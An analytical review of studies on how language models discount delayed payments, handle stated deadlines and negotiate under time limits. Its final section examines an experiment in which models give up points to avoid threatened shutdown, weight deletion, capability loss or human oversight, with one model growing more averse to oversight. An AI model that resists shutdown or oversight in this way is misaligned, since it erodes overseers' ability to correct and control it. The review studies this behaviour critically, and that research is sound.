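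Each switching question gives a discount factor, which is the sooner amount divided by the later amount that is worth the same. If 19 cents in one week is worth the same as 20 cents in four weeks, the factor is 0.95. The experimenters define manipulability as the average factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. On this list it can reach 0.33, the difference between 0.95 and 0.62.

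Of the twelve models, only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which reason before they answer, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, discounting more steeply when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 27B gave identical answers in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same question.

Grok-3 was consistent in the everyday sense because its answer never changed, but it ignored an instruction that should have changed it. It would also be a mistake to assume that a larger change is more accurate. "Present-oriented" does not specify how many cents a person should give up, so a model that gives up seven of the 20 is not necessarily more accurate than one that gives up three. The measure is good evidence about the direction of the change, but poor evidence about how large it should be.

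The same experimenters also varied the identity and setting in the prompt. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when the prompt made them a finance minister and less patient when it described a national disaster with scarce resources. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no difference in any of the 12 models. Inflation and interest rates vary by country and could affect a choice about money, but they matter little when the options differ by only three weeks and a few cents.

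The list is also too coarse to rank patient models. Waiting three weeks for 20 cents instead of taking 19 cents earns about 5 per cent, or 143 per cent a year with compounding. All the models in the study by Fish and colleagues, whose best-fitting rates were mostly between 5 and 12 per cent a year, should therefore switch at the same question. When models do differ on this list, the differences are large. In the published transcripts, the model from the earlier example switched at 16 cents, another switched at 19 cents, which implies a k below 0.0026 per day, and a DeepSeek model switched at 14 cents, which implies a k between 0.018 and 0.024 per day.

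Asking for a single question number also hides whether a model would go back and forth if it faced the eight choices separately.

### Moving both payments back

All of these instruments keep the date of the sooner payment fixed, so none can test for the preference reversal that distinguishes hyperbolic discounting from the simple-interest rule in the previous section.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including hyperbolic discounting. For each bias, the researchers wrote a pair of questions that differ in one respect. GPT-4o adapted the pair to 200 management scenarios, with five versions of each, for a total of 1,000 pairs per bias. Each model answered the two questions in separate conversations, reasoning freely before it chose a point on a scale. The score is the difference between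 the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive when the answers differ in the direction of the human bias.

The average score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored highest at 0.80, followed by Qwen2.5 72B at 0.42 and Llama 3.1 70B at 0.41. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.03. Size and general ability did not clearly predict how biased a model was across the 30 tests.

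If the two questions differ only by an equal delay added to both payments, a positive score means that the model is more willing to wait when both dates are distant. GPT-4o's score would then be modest evidence that real hyperbolic discounting, rather than the simple-interest rule, explains the curve that Mazeika and colleagues found. The evidence would be only modest because the scenarios concern managers' decisions, and the model could reasonably treat a firm's immediate needs as more pressing than its distant ones.

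The size of the score is hard to interpret. A drop from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale gives 0.33, and a drop from 3 to 1 gives 0.67, although the model moved two points both times. A score near zero also doesn't show that a model is consistent, because a program that chose at random scored zero on average when its shifts in the two directions cancelled out. Llama 3.2 1B also scored zero, and it failed to choose any option in a third of all the tests. The spread of scores across the 1,000 pairs would distinguish a model that never changes its answer from one that changes it at random.

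### The language of the question

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) was an early test of whether the language of the prompt affects patience. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number after a further wait of 1 to 36 months. The larger sum corresponded to an annual return of between 5 and 200 per cent. Another instance of GPT translated the questions, which were put in 22 languages. "Tokens" were an invented currency, used to keep the sums the same across languages.

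GPT-3.5 had no discount rate to measure. It chose the later payment in 22 per cent of cases on average, and that share stayed about the same whether the return was 5 or 200 per cent. For a 12-month wait, those returns meant a later payment of 1,050 or 3,000 tokens. The model could tell which amount was larger, because it responded to the amounts when both payments arrived at the same time. Goli and Singh call this pattern a lexicographic preference, meaning that the model decides by time and considers the amount only to break a tie.

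GPT-4 responded to the return but chose the later payment even less often, in 16 per cent of cases. The share ranged from 5 per cent in Russian to 29 per cent in Malay.

Goli and Singh tested whether the differences follow a pattern that the economist Keith Chen and others have reported in people, in which speakers of languages with weak future marking save and plan more. These languages, such as German, let a speaker describe a future event in the present tense, as in "I go to the cinema tomorrow". Languages with strong future marking, such as English, usually require a marker such as "will". The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for GPT-4's annual discount rate in each group of languages.

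| Prompt | Weak future marking (10 languages) | Strong future marking (12 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 172–195% | 195–221% |
| Reasoning first | 121–137% | 130–147% |

GPT-4 was slightly more patient in the languages with weak future marking, as the human pattern predicts. The intervals for the two groups met at 195 per cent when the model gave only an answer, and overlapped when it reasoned first. Changing the response format had a much larger effect than changing the language group. The ranking of the languages by patience also changed with the model and the prompt.

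These languages differ in more than the grammar of the future tense. GPT-4 may have associated each language with the economic conditions or financial writing of the places where people speak it. A model could reasonably treat the language of a prompt as information about the user when money and inflation are at stake, but that justification is weak here because the payments are in a fictional currency with no country or inflation rate. A bilingual user who asked GPT-4 the same question in Malay and Russian would have had little reason to expect different advice.

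### Why some models look patient and others impatient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that language models discount several times less steeply than people, while Goli and Singh report that GPT-4 is far less patient than people. These findings no longer seem contradictory when the rates are in the same unit, so the table converts each estimate into the value of $100 that arrives 180 days after the sooner payment.

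| Chooser | Estimate | Value of $100 after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 per day | $69 |
| People without addiction, questionnaire | k = 0.013 per day | $30 |
| Qwen3-4B, median of the search | k = 0.018 per day | $24 |
| GPT-4, questions in English and dollars | 119% a year | $68 |
| People in two experiments with Danish kroner | 25% and 28% a year | $90 and $89 |
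| GPT-4o, test by Fish and colleagues | 6.7% a year | $97 |

Qwen3-4B's answers to the questionnaire and GPT-4's answers in English imply almost the same value for the delayed $100. Qwen3-4B looks patient and GPT-4 looks impatient because the researchers compared them with different groups of people. Kirby's subjects, the comparison group for Qwen3-4B, valued the money at $30, while the subjects in the Danish experiments, which Goli and Singh used as a benchmark for GPT-4, valued it at about $90. Swapping the comparison groups would reverse both results.

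The human groups differ because Kirby's items offer small sums, which people discount steeply, and always offer the sooner payment today. Any doubts about whether the later payment will arrive can therefore affect people's choices too. Goli and Singh's own questions place the sooner payment a month away, so a special preference for money today cannot explain GPT-4's high rates.

Some disagreements remain whichever human benchmark is used. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 discounted more steeply than even the people in the psychology experiment they copied, and Qwen3-4B's figure falls from $69 to $24 when the instrument changes. The gap between GPT-4o's $97 and the older GPT-4's $68 is also larger than most differences between prompts would suggest.

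The range of offers may explain part of that last gap. The test by Fish and colleagues cannot measure a rate above 20 per cent a year, while returns in Goli and Singh's experiment went up to 200 per cent, and the later sum in the boundary search could reach 20 times the immediate one. But GPT-4o's estimate was well within the 20 per cent limit, so the limit alone can't explain its low rate.

The prompts also put the model in different roles. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to assume it was a survey participant, which encourages it to imitate how people answer surveys. The default persona for the Qwen models had a stable job. Fish and colleagues asked for a decision on behalf of a user. A model could follow each instruction correctly and still show three different discount rates, just as a financial adviser might recommend saving to a client but spend their own money freely.

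Reasoning before answering can make a model more or less patient. It lowered GPT-4's discount rate from about 200 per cent to about 130 per cent, but made Qwen3-4B turn down almost any later payment. When GPT-4 reasoned, it wrote more about risk and uncertainty as the wait grew longer, and more about urgent needs as the return rose. Those topics are relevant to a person's choice, but the prompt contained no information about the chance of non-payment or the participant's bills, so the model had to make assumptions about them. Different models or prompts may lead to different assumptions.

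The unit of time also varies between instruments. Kirby's items state delays in days, the eight-question list uses weeks, and Goli and Singh used months. These studies differ in model, currency and role too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the unit. A test could isolate it by stating the same wait as "28 days" and "four weeks" in otherwise identical prompts. It could also replace the wait with a calendar date, as long as the prompt gave today's date.

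## Choices under a stated deadline

No discount rate is correct in itself, so if a model's rate moves from 5 to 12 per cent when the wording changes, an experimenter can call the model inconsistent but cannot say which answer was wrong. When a prompt sets a deadline for receiving the benefit and only one option meets it, that option is the correct choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models choose it by giving each of 30 models 960 versions of one investment question.

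### The prompts

Every version of the prompt offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' sample prompt, the model is the head of a household and has to choose "the best investment". A separate line states the deadline: "You must select the option that provides the greatest benefit for this time horizon", followed by a period such as two years. Nine conditions use horizons from one month to 50 years, and a tenth omits the line.

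The 960 prompts cover every combination of these ten conditions, three sums, two orders of the options, two label styles (a and b, or x and y) and eight scenario framings (10 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 8). Some framings cast the model as an individual or a committee. Others ask for step-by-step reasoning or a brief justification, or stress the tradeoff or long-term thinking.

At each horizon, a model answers 96 prompts, grouped into 48 pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ only in which payment is listed first. Each pair accounts for about two percentage points of order stability.

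Seventeen of the 30 entries are Qwen models with between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters, and three of those are repeat entries with reasoning switched on. Four more are small open models from other developers. The other nine are commercial systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nearly all the large commercial models pass the deadline test, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues' conclusion that most models fail it applies largely to small open models.

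### Which horizons have a correct answer

| Horizon | What arrives in time | Choice that pays most by the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 months | Nothing | Neither |
| 6 months | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1, 2 or 5 years | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 years | Both | The larger sum |
| 20 or 50 years | Both | The larger sum, at ordinary returns |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues measure deadline coherence only at horizons of one, two and five years, where no option repeats the stated horizon and the model has to work out which payment comes in time. At six months and ten years, one option's delivery time matches the horizon word for word, so a model could answer correctly by picking the option that contains the same phrase.

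At horizons of ten years or more, both payments arrive, so the choice depends on what the $20,000 could earn in the nine and a half years before the larger sum is paid. It would have to earn about 18 per cent a year to match $100,000, 33 per cent to match $300,000 and 40 per cent to match $500,000. These rates are the same whether the horizon is ten, 20 or 50 years, because both sums can grow at the same rate after the tenth year. Although Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat choices beyond ten years as a matter of preference, a consistent chooser should therefore give the same answer at all three horizons.

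At one and three months, choosing the $20,000 is defensible because a payment a few months late is usually better than one almost ten years late. But if only money received by the deadline counts, both options are worth nothing, and a model that has to name one may as well choose based on the order in which they are listed.

The scoring also assumes, as mentioned at the start, that "benefit" counts only money received. Suppose the resale value of a promise also counts, and buyers want a return of 10 per cent a year. One year from now, a promise of $100,000 with nine years left would sell for about $42,400, while the $20,000 would have grown to about $21,000. On this reading the ten-year option is better at every horizon, and a model that always took the $20,000 at short horizons would be wrong each time. There is little sign in the results that any of the four models below uses this reading,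 because all of them usually take the $20,000 when the horizon is six months.

### Results for four models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues publish full figures for four models that they chose to represent different patterns. Qwen3-4B can write out reasoning before it answers, but they ran it here with that feature off. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a revision from July 2025, never writes any. The table gives the share of prompts in which each model chose the ten-year payment, followed by its order stability in brackets.

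| Horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (98%) | 96% (92%) | 94% (92%) | 88% (92%) |
| 1 month | 42% (29%) | 34% (31%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| 3 months | 34% (31%) | 8% (83%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| 6 months | 14% (73%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| 1 year | 55% (23%) | 47% (6%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| 2 years | 82% (65%) | 50% (0%) | 0% (100%) | 1% (98%) |
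| 5 years | 92% (83%) | 53% (6%) | 0% (100%) | 3% (94%) |
| 10 years | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| 20 years | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99% (98%) | 95% (90%) |
| 50 years | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 97% (98%) | 82% (73%) |

Deadline coherence is the share of correct choices at horizons of one, two and five years. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored 100 per cent, and GPT-5.4 made very few mistakes.

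Qwen3-4B scored 24 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Its answers with two-year and five-year deadlines were fairly stable but wrong. With a two-year deadline, it gave the same answer in both orders in 31 pairs, always choosing the payment that comes eight years too late. With a five-year deadline, it did so in 40 of 48 pairs.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues say this model responds most smoothly to the horizon, citing a rise in long-term choices from 34 per cent at three months to 92 per cent at five years. Their summary omits the fall to 14 per cent at six months, the only short horizon that repeats the wording of an option. The model seems to associate long horizons loosely with long-term options and to favour whichever option repeats the horizon's words. It could do both without working out whether a payment arrives in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that turning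 on written reasoning did not fix the problem in the small Qwen3 models, whose answers they still describe as graded but incoherent.

The revised model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored exactly 50 per cent, not by guessing but by mostly choosing according to the order of the options. When the options swapped places, it changed its answer in all 48 pairs at two years and in 45 of 48 at both one year and five years. Of the eight simple rules that Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared with its choices, "take the option listed first" fitted best. The six pairs in which its answer stayed the same show some response to the deadline. It chose the $20,000 in all three at one year and the later payment in all three at five years, which is the wrong choice for a five-year deadline.

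This finding weakens the opening example. The same model correctly chose the $20,000 there with an eight-month horizon, but the $20,000 was listed first. At six months the model picks the $20,000 in either order, and at one year it nearly always picks whichever option comes first. Eight months falls between the two, so the model may have answered correctly because of the deadline or because of the option's position. Running the prompt with the options swapped would show which. Elsewhere in the same paper, a sample reply to what appears to be the same eight-month prompt chooses the $500,000.

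Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this model as coherent and stable below six months, governed by position from one to five years, and coherent and stable again from ten years on. The figures do not support their description of horizons below six months. With a one-month horizon, the model's order stability was 31 per cent, so the order of the options decided the answer in 33 of the 48 pairs. Coherence has no meaning at that horizon either, because neither payment arrives within a month. The instability is a less serious fault than it is at two years, since a model may reasonably go by position when neither option is any use, but it means that the stable region begins somewhere between one month and six months.

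They also suggest that training the model never to write out its reasoning replaced a graded response with a set of fixed answers. But only one of the 30 models they list is a revised model, and the revision may have changed other things too, so the cause is uncertain.

### An average that hides the order of the options

With no horizon in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order of the options. It chose the ten-year payment 100 per cent of the time when the $20,000 came first and 23 per cent of the time when the ten-year payment came first. The overall rate of 62 per cent would, by itself, suggest a mild preference for waiting.

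| Model, no horizon stated | $20,000 listed first | Ten-year payment listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Very different patterns of choice can produce the same average of 62 per cent. A model with a firm opinion about every scenario might favour waiting in 62 per cent of them, and its order stability would be 100 per cent. A model that answered at random, choosing the later payment with a probability of 0.62 each time, would give the same answer twice in 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53 per cent, of pairs. Haiku's order stability was only 23 per cent. It always chose the later payment when that payment was listed second, so its two answers agreed only in the pairs where it also chose the later payment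 when that was listed first.

Haiku chose the second option in 85 of the 96 prompts. In the other 11 it chose the first, which was always the ten-year payment, so it still leaned slightly towards waiting. Sonnet 4.6 also chose the second option in 85 of 96. If a user asked either model whether to take money soon or wait, it would usually recommend whichever option the user mentioned last.

At one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has the opposite bias, towards the first option, so an experimenter can't correct for position with the same adjustment for every model. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias but conceals how much it affected the answers. The overall share of long-term choices across all 960 prompts also conceals what produced it. A chooser who always took the best-paying option, and the $20,000 when nothing arrives in time, would make long-term choices 40 per cent of the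 time. The share was 39 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 37 per cent for GPT-5.4, but a model that couldn't take deadlines into account could also come close to 40 per cent.

### The size of the reward and the framing

When there is no horizon, a larger later sum is a good reason to choose it more often.

| Model, no horizon stated | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
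| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues count GPT-5.4's rise in its favour and describe most other models as unresponsive to reward. The offers are too generous to show this for the two Qwen models, because a model that almost always waits for $100,000 can hardly wait more often for $500,000. Later sums of $25,000 and $40,000, or returns of about 2 and 8 per cent a year, would be a better test, because the discount rates that Fish and colleagues measured for most models lie around that range. Compared with those rates, GPT-5.4's choices at $100,000 look rather impatient, since it gave up a return of 18 per cent a year in 12 of 32 prompts. Those choices may reflect a risk of non-payment, though the prompt doesn't mention one.

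The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, each changed their answer with the order in four of the 48 pairs. Both always chose the later payment at $300,000 and $500,000, so all of these reversals must have come at $100,000, where the choice was closest.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found the same pattern in choices about risk. They had 12 models choose between assets with different average returns and levels of risk. The models ranked the assets consistently, but moving an asset to another position in the list could change the value they placed on it. This affected their choices only when two assets were close in value.

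A simple formula shows why. Let v be the advantage of the later payment on the scale of scores that a model uses to pick its next token, and let b be a bonus for whichever option comes second:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + b)) when the later payment comes second

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v − b)) when it comes first

If we treat Sonnet 4.6's shares of 94 and 17 per cent as the probabilities for a single typical prompt, then v = 0.58 and b = 2.17, so an option's position counted for almost four times as much as its content. If v were 6 and b stayed the same, the probabilities would be 99.97 and 97.9 per cent, and an experimenter would hardly notice the bias. High stability across option orders may therefore mean that a model has no position bias, or only that it strongly preferred one option.

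However, closeness in value probably doesn't explain Haiku's reversals. Haiku reversed its answer in 37 pairs, and only 16 pairs offered $100,000, so at least 21 of the reversals were among the 32 pairs that offered $300,000 or $500,000. If Haiku found $20,000 in six months about as good as both $300,000 and $500,000 in ten years, the amounts had little effect on its choices.

Changing the scenario moved the default preference by more than 20 percentage points in some models and hardly at all in others. Some of that movement may be legitimate when there is no deadline. But with a deadline of one to five years, the scenario doesn't change which payment arrives in time, so a coherent model should give the same answer in all eight scenarios. Most models did better when the prompt had them act as a committee or stressed the tradeoff, and worse when it presented the decision as a personal choice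 or added nothing to the basic version.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that framing also pushed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 towards opposite choices at these horizons, but their own order-stability figures nearly rule this out. At two years, the model's choice reversed in every pair when the options were swapped, so each framing must have produced equal numbers of choices for the two payments. At one year, only three pairs did not reverse, and all three favoured the sooner payment of $20,000, so no framing can have made the model favour the later one. At five years, no framing can have made it favour the $20,000. The order of the options therefore explains nearly all of this model's choices at the horizons where the deadline should decide them.

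### Working out the date, or a cutoff at ten years

The three Claude models chose the ten-year payment in 0 to 3 per cent of prompts at every horizon below ten years, and in 99 per cent at ten. This result doesn't show whether the models check that the payment can arrive within the horizon or apply a fixed rule, "under ten years, choose the short-term option". They would switch at ten years either way, because that is when the payment arrives. Rios-Sialer and colleagues take the switch as evidence of the fixed rule, but they describe GPT-5.4, which switches in almost the same way, as aware of the horizon.

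Rios-Sialer and colleagues have better evidence from the longer horizons. At 20 and 50 years, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 went back to choosing largely by position, which the researchers explain by saying that the rule no longer applies. But a model that does check the dates could behave the same way. Once both payments arrive in time, the deadline no longer favors either one, so the model faces the same choice as when there is no horizon, which these two models make by position.

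The results at exactly ten years are harder to reconcile with this defence. Both payments also arrive in time at that horizon, so a model that chose by position whenever the deadline allowed either payment should do so at ten years as well as at 20. Instead, the Claude models chose the larger payment almost every time. Ten years is the horizon that repeats the larger option's wording, and a tendency to match words would explain the difference. The smaller Claude models therefore probably rely on the wording at ten years, but this does not show how they reach their correct answers at one, two and five years. Opus 4.7 kept choosing the larger payment at 20 and 50 years, with 98 per cent order stability, and its answers give no evidence that it applies a cutoff rather than checking the dates.

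GPT-5.4's share of long-term choices fell from 100 per cent at a ten-year horizon to 82 per cent at 50 years, and its order stability fell to 73 per cent. A later assessment date does not make the earlier payment more attractive, so this is a clearer inconsistency than any in Opus 4.7's answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues nevertheless call GPT-5.4 the closest of the models to rational choice.

An experimenter would have to change the delivery dates to separate the explanations. The table compares three ways of choosing: taking the larger of the payments that arrive in time, applying a fixed cutoff at ten years, and taking the payment dated closest to the horizon. The earlier payment is always $20,000 in six months.

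| Later payment due | Horizon | Check of dates | Ten-year cutoff | Closest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 years | 7 years | $20,000 | $20,000 | Later payment |
| 4 years | 5 years | Later payment | $20,000 | Later payment |
| 15 years | 12 years | $20,000 | Later payment | Later payment |

The first row comes from the actual experiment, and all three methods give the same answer for it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the closest date and checking for delivery give identical answers with the dates they used. A seven-year horizon would have distinguished the two. The closest-date rule is worth testing because it also predicts that a model will take the six-month payment at horizons of one and three months, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always did.

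Rios-Sialer and colleagues generated 4,588 investment prompts with different sums, delivery dates and horizons for their experiments on the internal activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Testing the Claude models and GPT-5.4 on some of these prompts would show whether the switch moves with the delivery date or stays at ten years.

Restating the horizon in another unit would test whether a model is matching words. If an option mentions "10 years", giving the horizon as "120 months" instead of "10 years" removes the shared phrase without changing the deadline. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) gives delays in days where possible, because "in a year" has calendar associations that "in 365 days" does not.

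### Deadlines among other considerations

In the investment prompts, a deadline of one to five years is enough to determine the answer. Real requests for advice usually include a time horizon among many other facts, and a model that can apply a deadline may still give it little weight in those requests.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, risk tolerance, investment timeline and other details, and asked each model to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the allocations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

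The client's stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 per cent of the weight in most models. Age and timeline carried far less, though GPT-5.4 weighted the details more evenly than the other models did. Ross and Lo summarise the imbalance by squaring each detail's fraction of the weight and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if a single detail carries all the weight. GPT-4o's allocations to shares scored 0.78, so one detail must have carried about 87 or 88 per cent, leaving at most 13 per cent for the timeline and everything else together.

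An adviser would normally steer a client who needs the money in two years away from shares, however much risk the client claims to accept. A weight of a few per cent for the timeline suggests that GPT-4o seldom does this. The evidence is indirect because the weights are averages over all clients. A model could advise the few clients with very short timelines correctly and still give the timeline a low weight overall. A more direct test, closer to what Rios-Sialer and colleagues did, would compare the advice for two clients who differ only in timeline.

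Requiring the models to search the web before answering made GPT-4o's cash allocations depend on a wider range of details, but made its share allocations depend even more on a single detail. So a lack of current market information does not fully explain GPT-4o's narrow focus.

### Deadlines that run out during a conversation

In a negotiation, the deadline comes closer with every message and the model has to keep track of it, whereas the horizon in an investment prompt stays fixed while the model answers. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer, one as the employer and one as the candidate, with a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, the speed of ordinary speech, and the prompt explained this rule.

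When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, compared with 97 when every message also gave the time remaining. The offers were about equally good, but agents that were told the time remaining were far more likely to accept one. In other negotiations, Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time. With a limit of five messages, the agents reached a deal 99 per cent of the time, although the failed negotiations under a time limit had typically run to more than five messages. The agents could reach an agreement but failed to act on a deadline that the prompt stated once and left them to track.

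An agent can reasonably change its behaviour when it sees a countdown, since "137 seconds left" gives it new information. Follow-up experiments in May 2026, which also included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, varied how the agents were told about time. Repeating the original limit in every message, which adds no information, did not reliably help. Telling the agents in words that time was short sometimes worked better than an exact countdown, even though the countdown is more informative. Asking the agents to estimate the elapsed time before each move helped some models and hurt others.

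## Moral dilemmas, repeated games and forecasts

A player in the last round of a game has no reason to protect its ability to score later. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used that fact to test why language models give up points to avoid a threatened shutdown or deletion.

### Three points and a penalty

In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt tells it to maximise its points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty with an intensity from 0 to 10. Five versions of the game each use a different penalty: a period of shutdown, a chance that someone deletes the model's weights, a temporary loss of its newest capabilities, less processing power, or human oversight of its internal processes. A sixth version has no penalty, and picking 2 earns the model free time.

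Mikaelson and colleagues ran each version 50 times at each of the 11 intensities on eight models, for a total of 550 runs of each version per model. They could not carry out the penalties, so the results show only how models respond to descriptions of them.

The game adapts an earlier experiment in which Geoff Keeling and colleagues threatened models with pain. Some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely", so the newer study uses concrete events and numbers.

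As in the money experiments, Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the choices. Here the switching point is the intensity at which a model takes the three points half the time. In 23 of the 48 pairs, the choices changed with intensity by a statistically significant amount. They then sorted all 48 pairs by the size of the change and by whether it was orderly.

| Class | What it requires | Pairs | Share |
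|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Large change, smooth at every step | 1 | 2.1% |
| Threshold | At least a medium change, smooth or in one jump | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak | A significant change that fails the tests above | 17 | 35.4% |
| No trade-off | Everything else | 26 | 54.2% |

The abstract's figure for coherent pairs, 10.4 per cent, covers the five pairs in the top two classes. The 8.3 per cent in the introduction covers only the threshold class. The one adaptive pair is Gemini 2.5 Pro facing a loss of capabilities. Three of the four threshold pairs are Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro facing deletion, and the fourth is GPT-4o facing a loss of processing power.

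The count of five coherent pairs in 48 probably understates how orderly the models were. To count as coherent, a pair must never move in the wrong direction between one intensity and the next, and 50 runs are too few for such a strict rule. If a model's true chance of taking the three points were 50 per cent at one intensity and 45 per cent at the next, its observed share would still rise more than a quarter of the time. When the choice involved losing capabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them. This was one of the largest changes in the study, but Mikaelson and colleagues class it as weak because the pattern was irregular.

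Other pairs in the weak class were erratic in a way chance can't explain. The published figures for Sonnet 4.5 and processing power are consistent with the model always taking the three points at intensities 0 and 2 and never at intensity 1.

The "no trade-off" class is also mixed. In 14 of its 26 pairs, the model's choices didn't vary at all with intensity. A model that takes the three points every time is consistently following the instruction to maximise points.

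Intensity 0 is a control because the prompt defines it as no penalty. GPT-4o failed this control in the shutdown game. By its fitted curve, it took the three points in only about 10 per cent of runs at intensity 0. The word "shutdown" seems to have influenced these choices more than the shutdown's length did. This pair is still one of the 23 with a significant effect, so that count includes some behaviour that has little to do with weighing penalties against points.

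The prompt about losing capabilities is also flawed, because it defines the ends of its scale as "no shutdown time" and "the longest shutdown imaginable", words that seem to come from the shutdown prompt. The study's only adaptive result was therefore measured on a scale that describes a different penalty.

### When the game is about to end

A model might avoid these penalties only because they would lower its score in later rounds. For example, if a player has 20 rounds left, each worth three points, a 10 per cent chance of deletion lowers its expected score by six points. Picking 3 instead of 2 gains only one point, so the player should pick 2. In the last round the same risk doesn't lower its score, so the player should pick 3 at every intensity.

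Mikaelson and colleagues added the sentence "This is the FINAL round of the game" to every prompt. If models had been protecting future points, this should have made them much less averse to the penalties. They collected only 10 samples at each intensity and tested six models because Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were no longer available.

The table gives the switching point in the original game and then in the final round. The prediction is that the model will accept more of the penalty to get the points in the final round, which would make the second number higher. A value above 10 means the model mostly took the points at every intensity, and a negative value means it mostly refused them even at intensity 0.

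| Penalty | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3.89 → 2.56 | 4.14 → 7.76 | 4.50 → 3.50 | 1.05 → 0.66 |
| Shutdown | −5.56 → −2.39 | 12.32 → 13.75 | 2.99 → 0.87 | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Loss of capabilities | 6.30 → 8.99 | 15.97 → 20.10 | 4.58 → 2.90 | 5.15 → 6.57 |
| Less processing power | 2.27 → 2.26 | No clear switch | 1.42 → 1.40 | 6.58 → 7.73 |
| Human oversight | 7.34 → 3.82 | No clear switch | 3.83 → 1.40 | 8.45 → 8.57 |

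Claude Sonnet 4.5's results differed most from the prediction. It gave up points more readily in the final round, and its switching point for shutdown fell from 2.99 to 0.87. Its results for processing power and oversight need checking, because their published final-round coefficients are identical to the last digit.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 barely changed. Claude responded clearly only to deletion and took the three points only when there was no chance of deletion. GPT-4o became much more averse to oversight, although oversight does not reduce the points in any round. The sixth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed no significant response to the penalties in either version.

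Mikaelson and colleagues find partial support for the prediction in GPT-5, because its aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. But the final-round test had a fifth as many runs, so an effect of exactly the original size would have had a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The loss of significance is therefore weak evidence that the model's aversion changed.

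GPT-5's choices about deletion are better evidence. Its fitted curves imply that it took the three points in about 44 per cent of runs in the original game and 64 per cent in the final round. The shift is in the predicted direction and too large to be due to sampling error, but it is incomplete, since a player who cared only about points would have taken them every time.

Mikaelson and colleagues report that GPT-4o's aversion to losing processing power weakened as predicted, because the slope of its curve flattened from −1.79 to −1.08. But the switching point did not move, so the model's choices became less sharp without its aversion to the penalty weakening.

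These results are evidence against the idea that the models were simply maximising points over a long game, but weaker evidence about what they were doing instead. Gemini's switching points stayed steady, as we would expect if it avoided deletion for its own sake, because such a model has no reason to change its answer in the final round. We would also expect steady switching points if the added sentence had no effect on the model.

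The comparison is also weak because the original prompt describes a single choice and never mentions later rounds. If it opened with "This is round 1 of 20", a point-maximising player would have a clear reason to be careful, and the final-round prompt would remove that reason.

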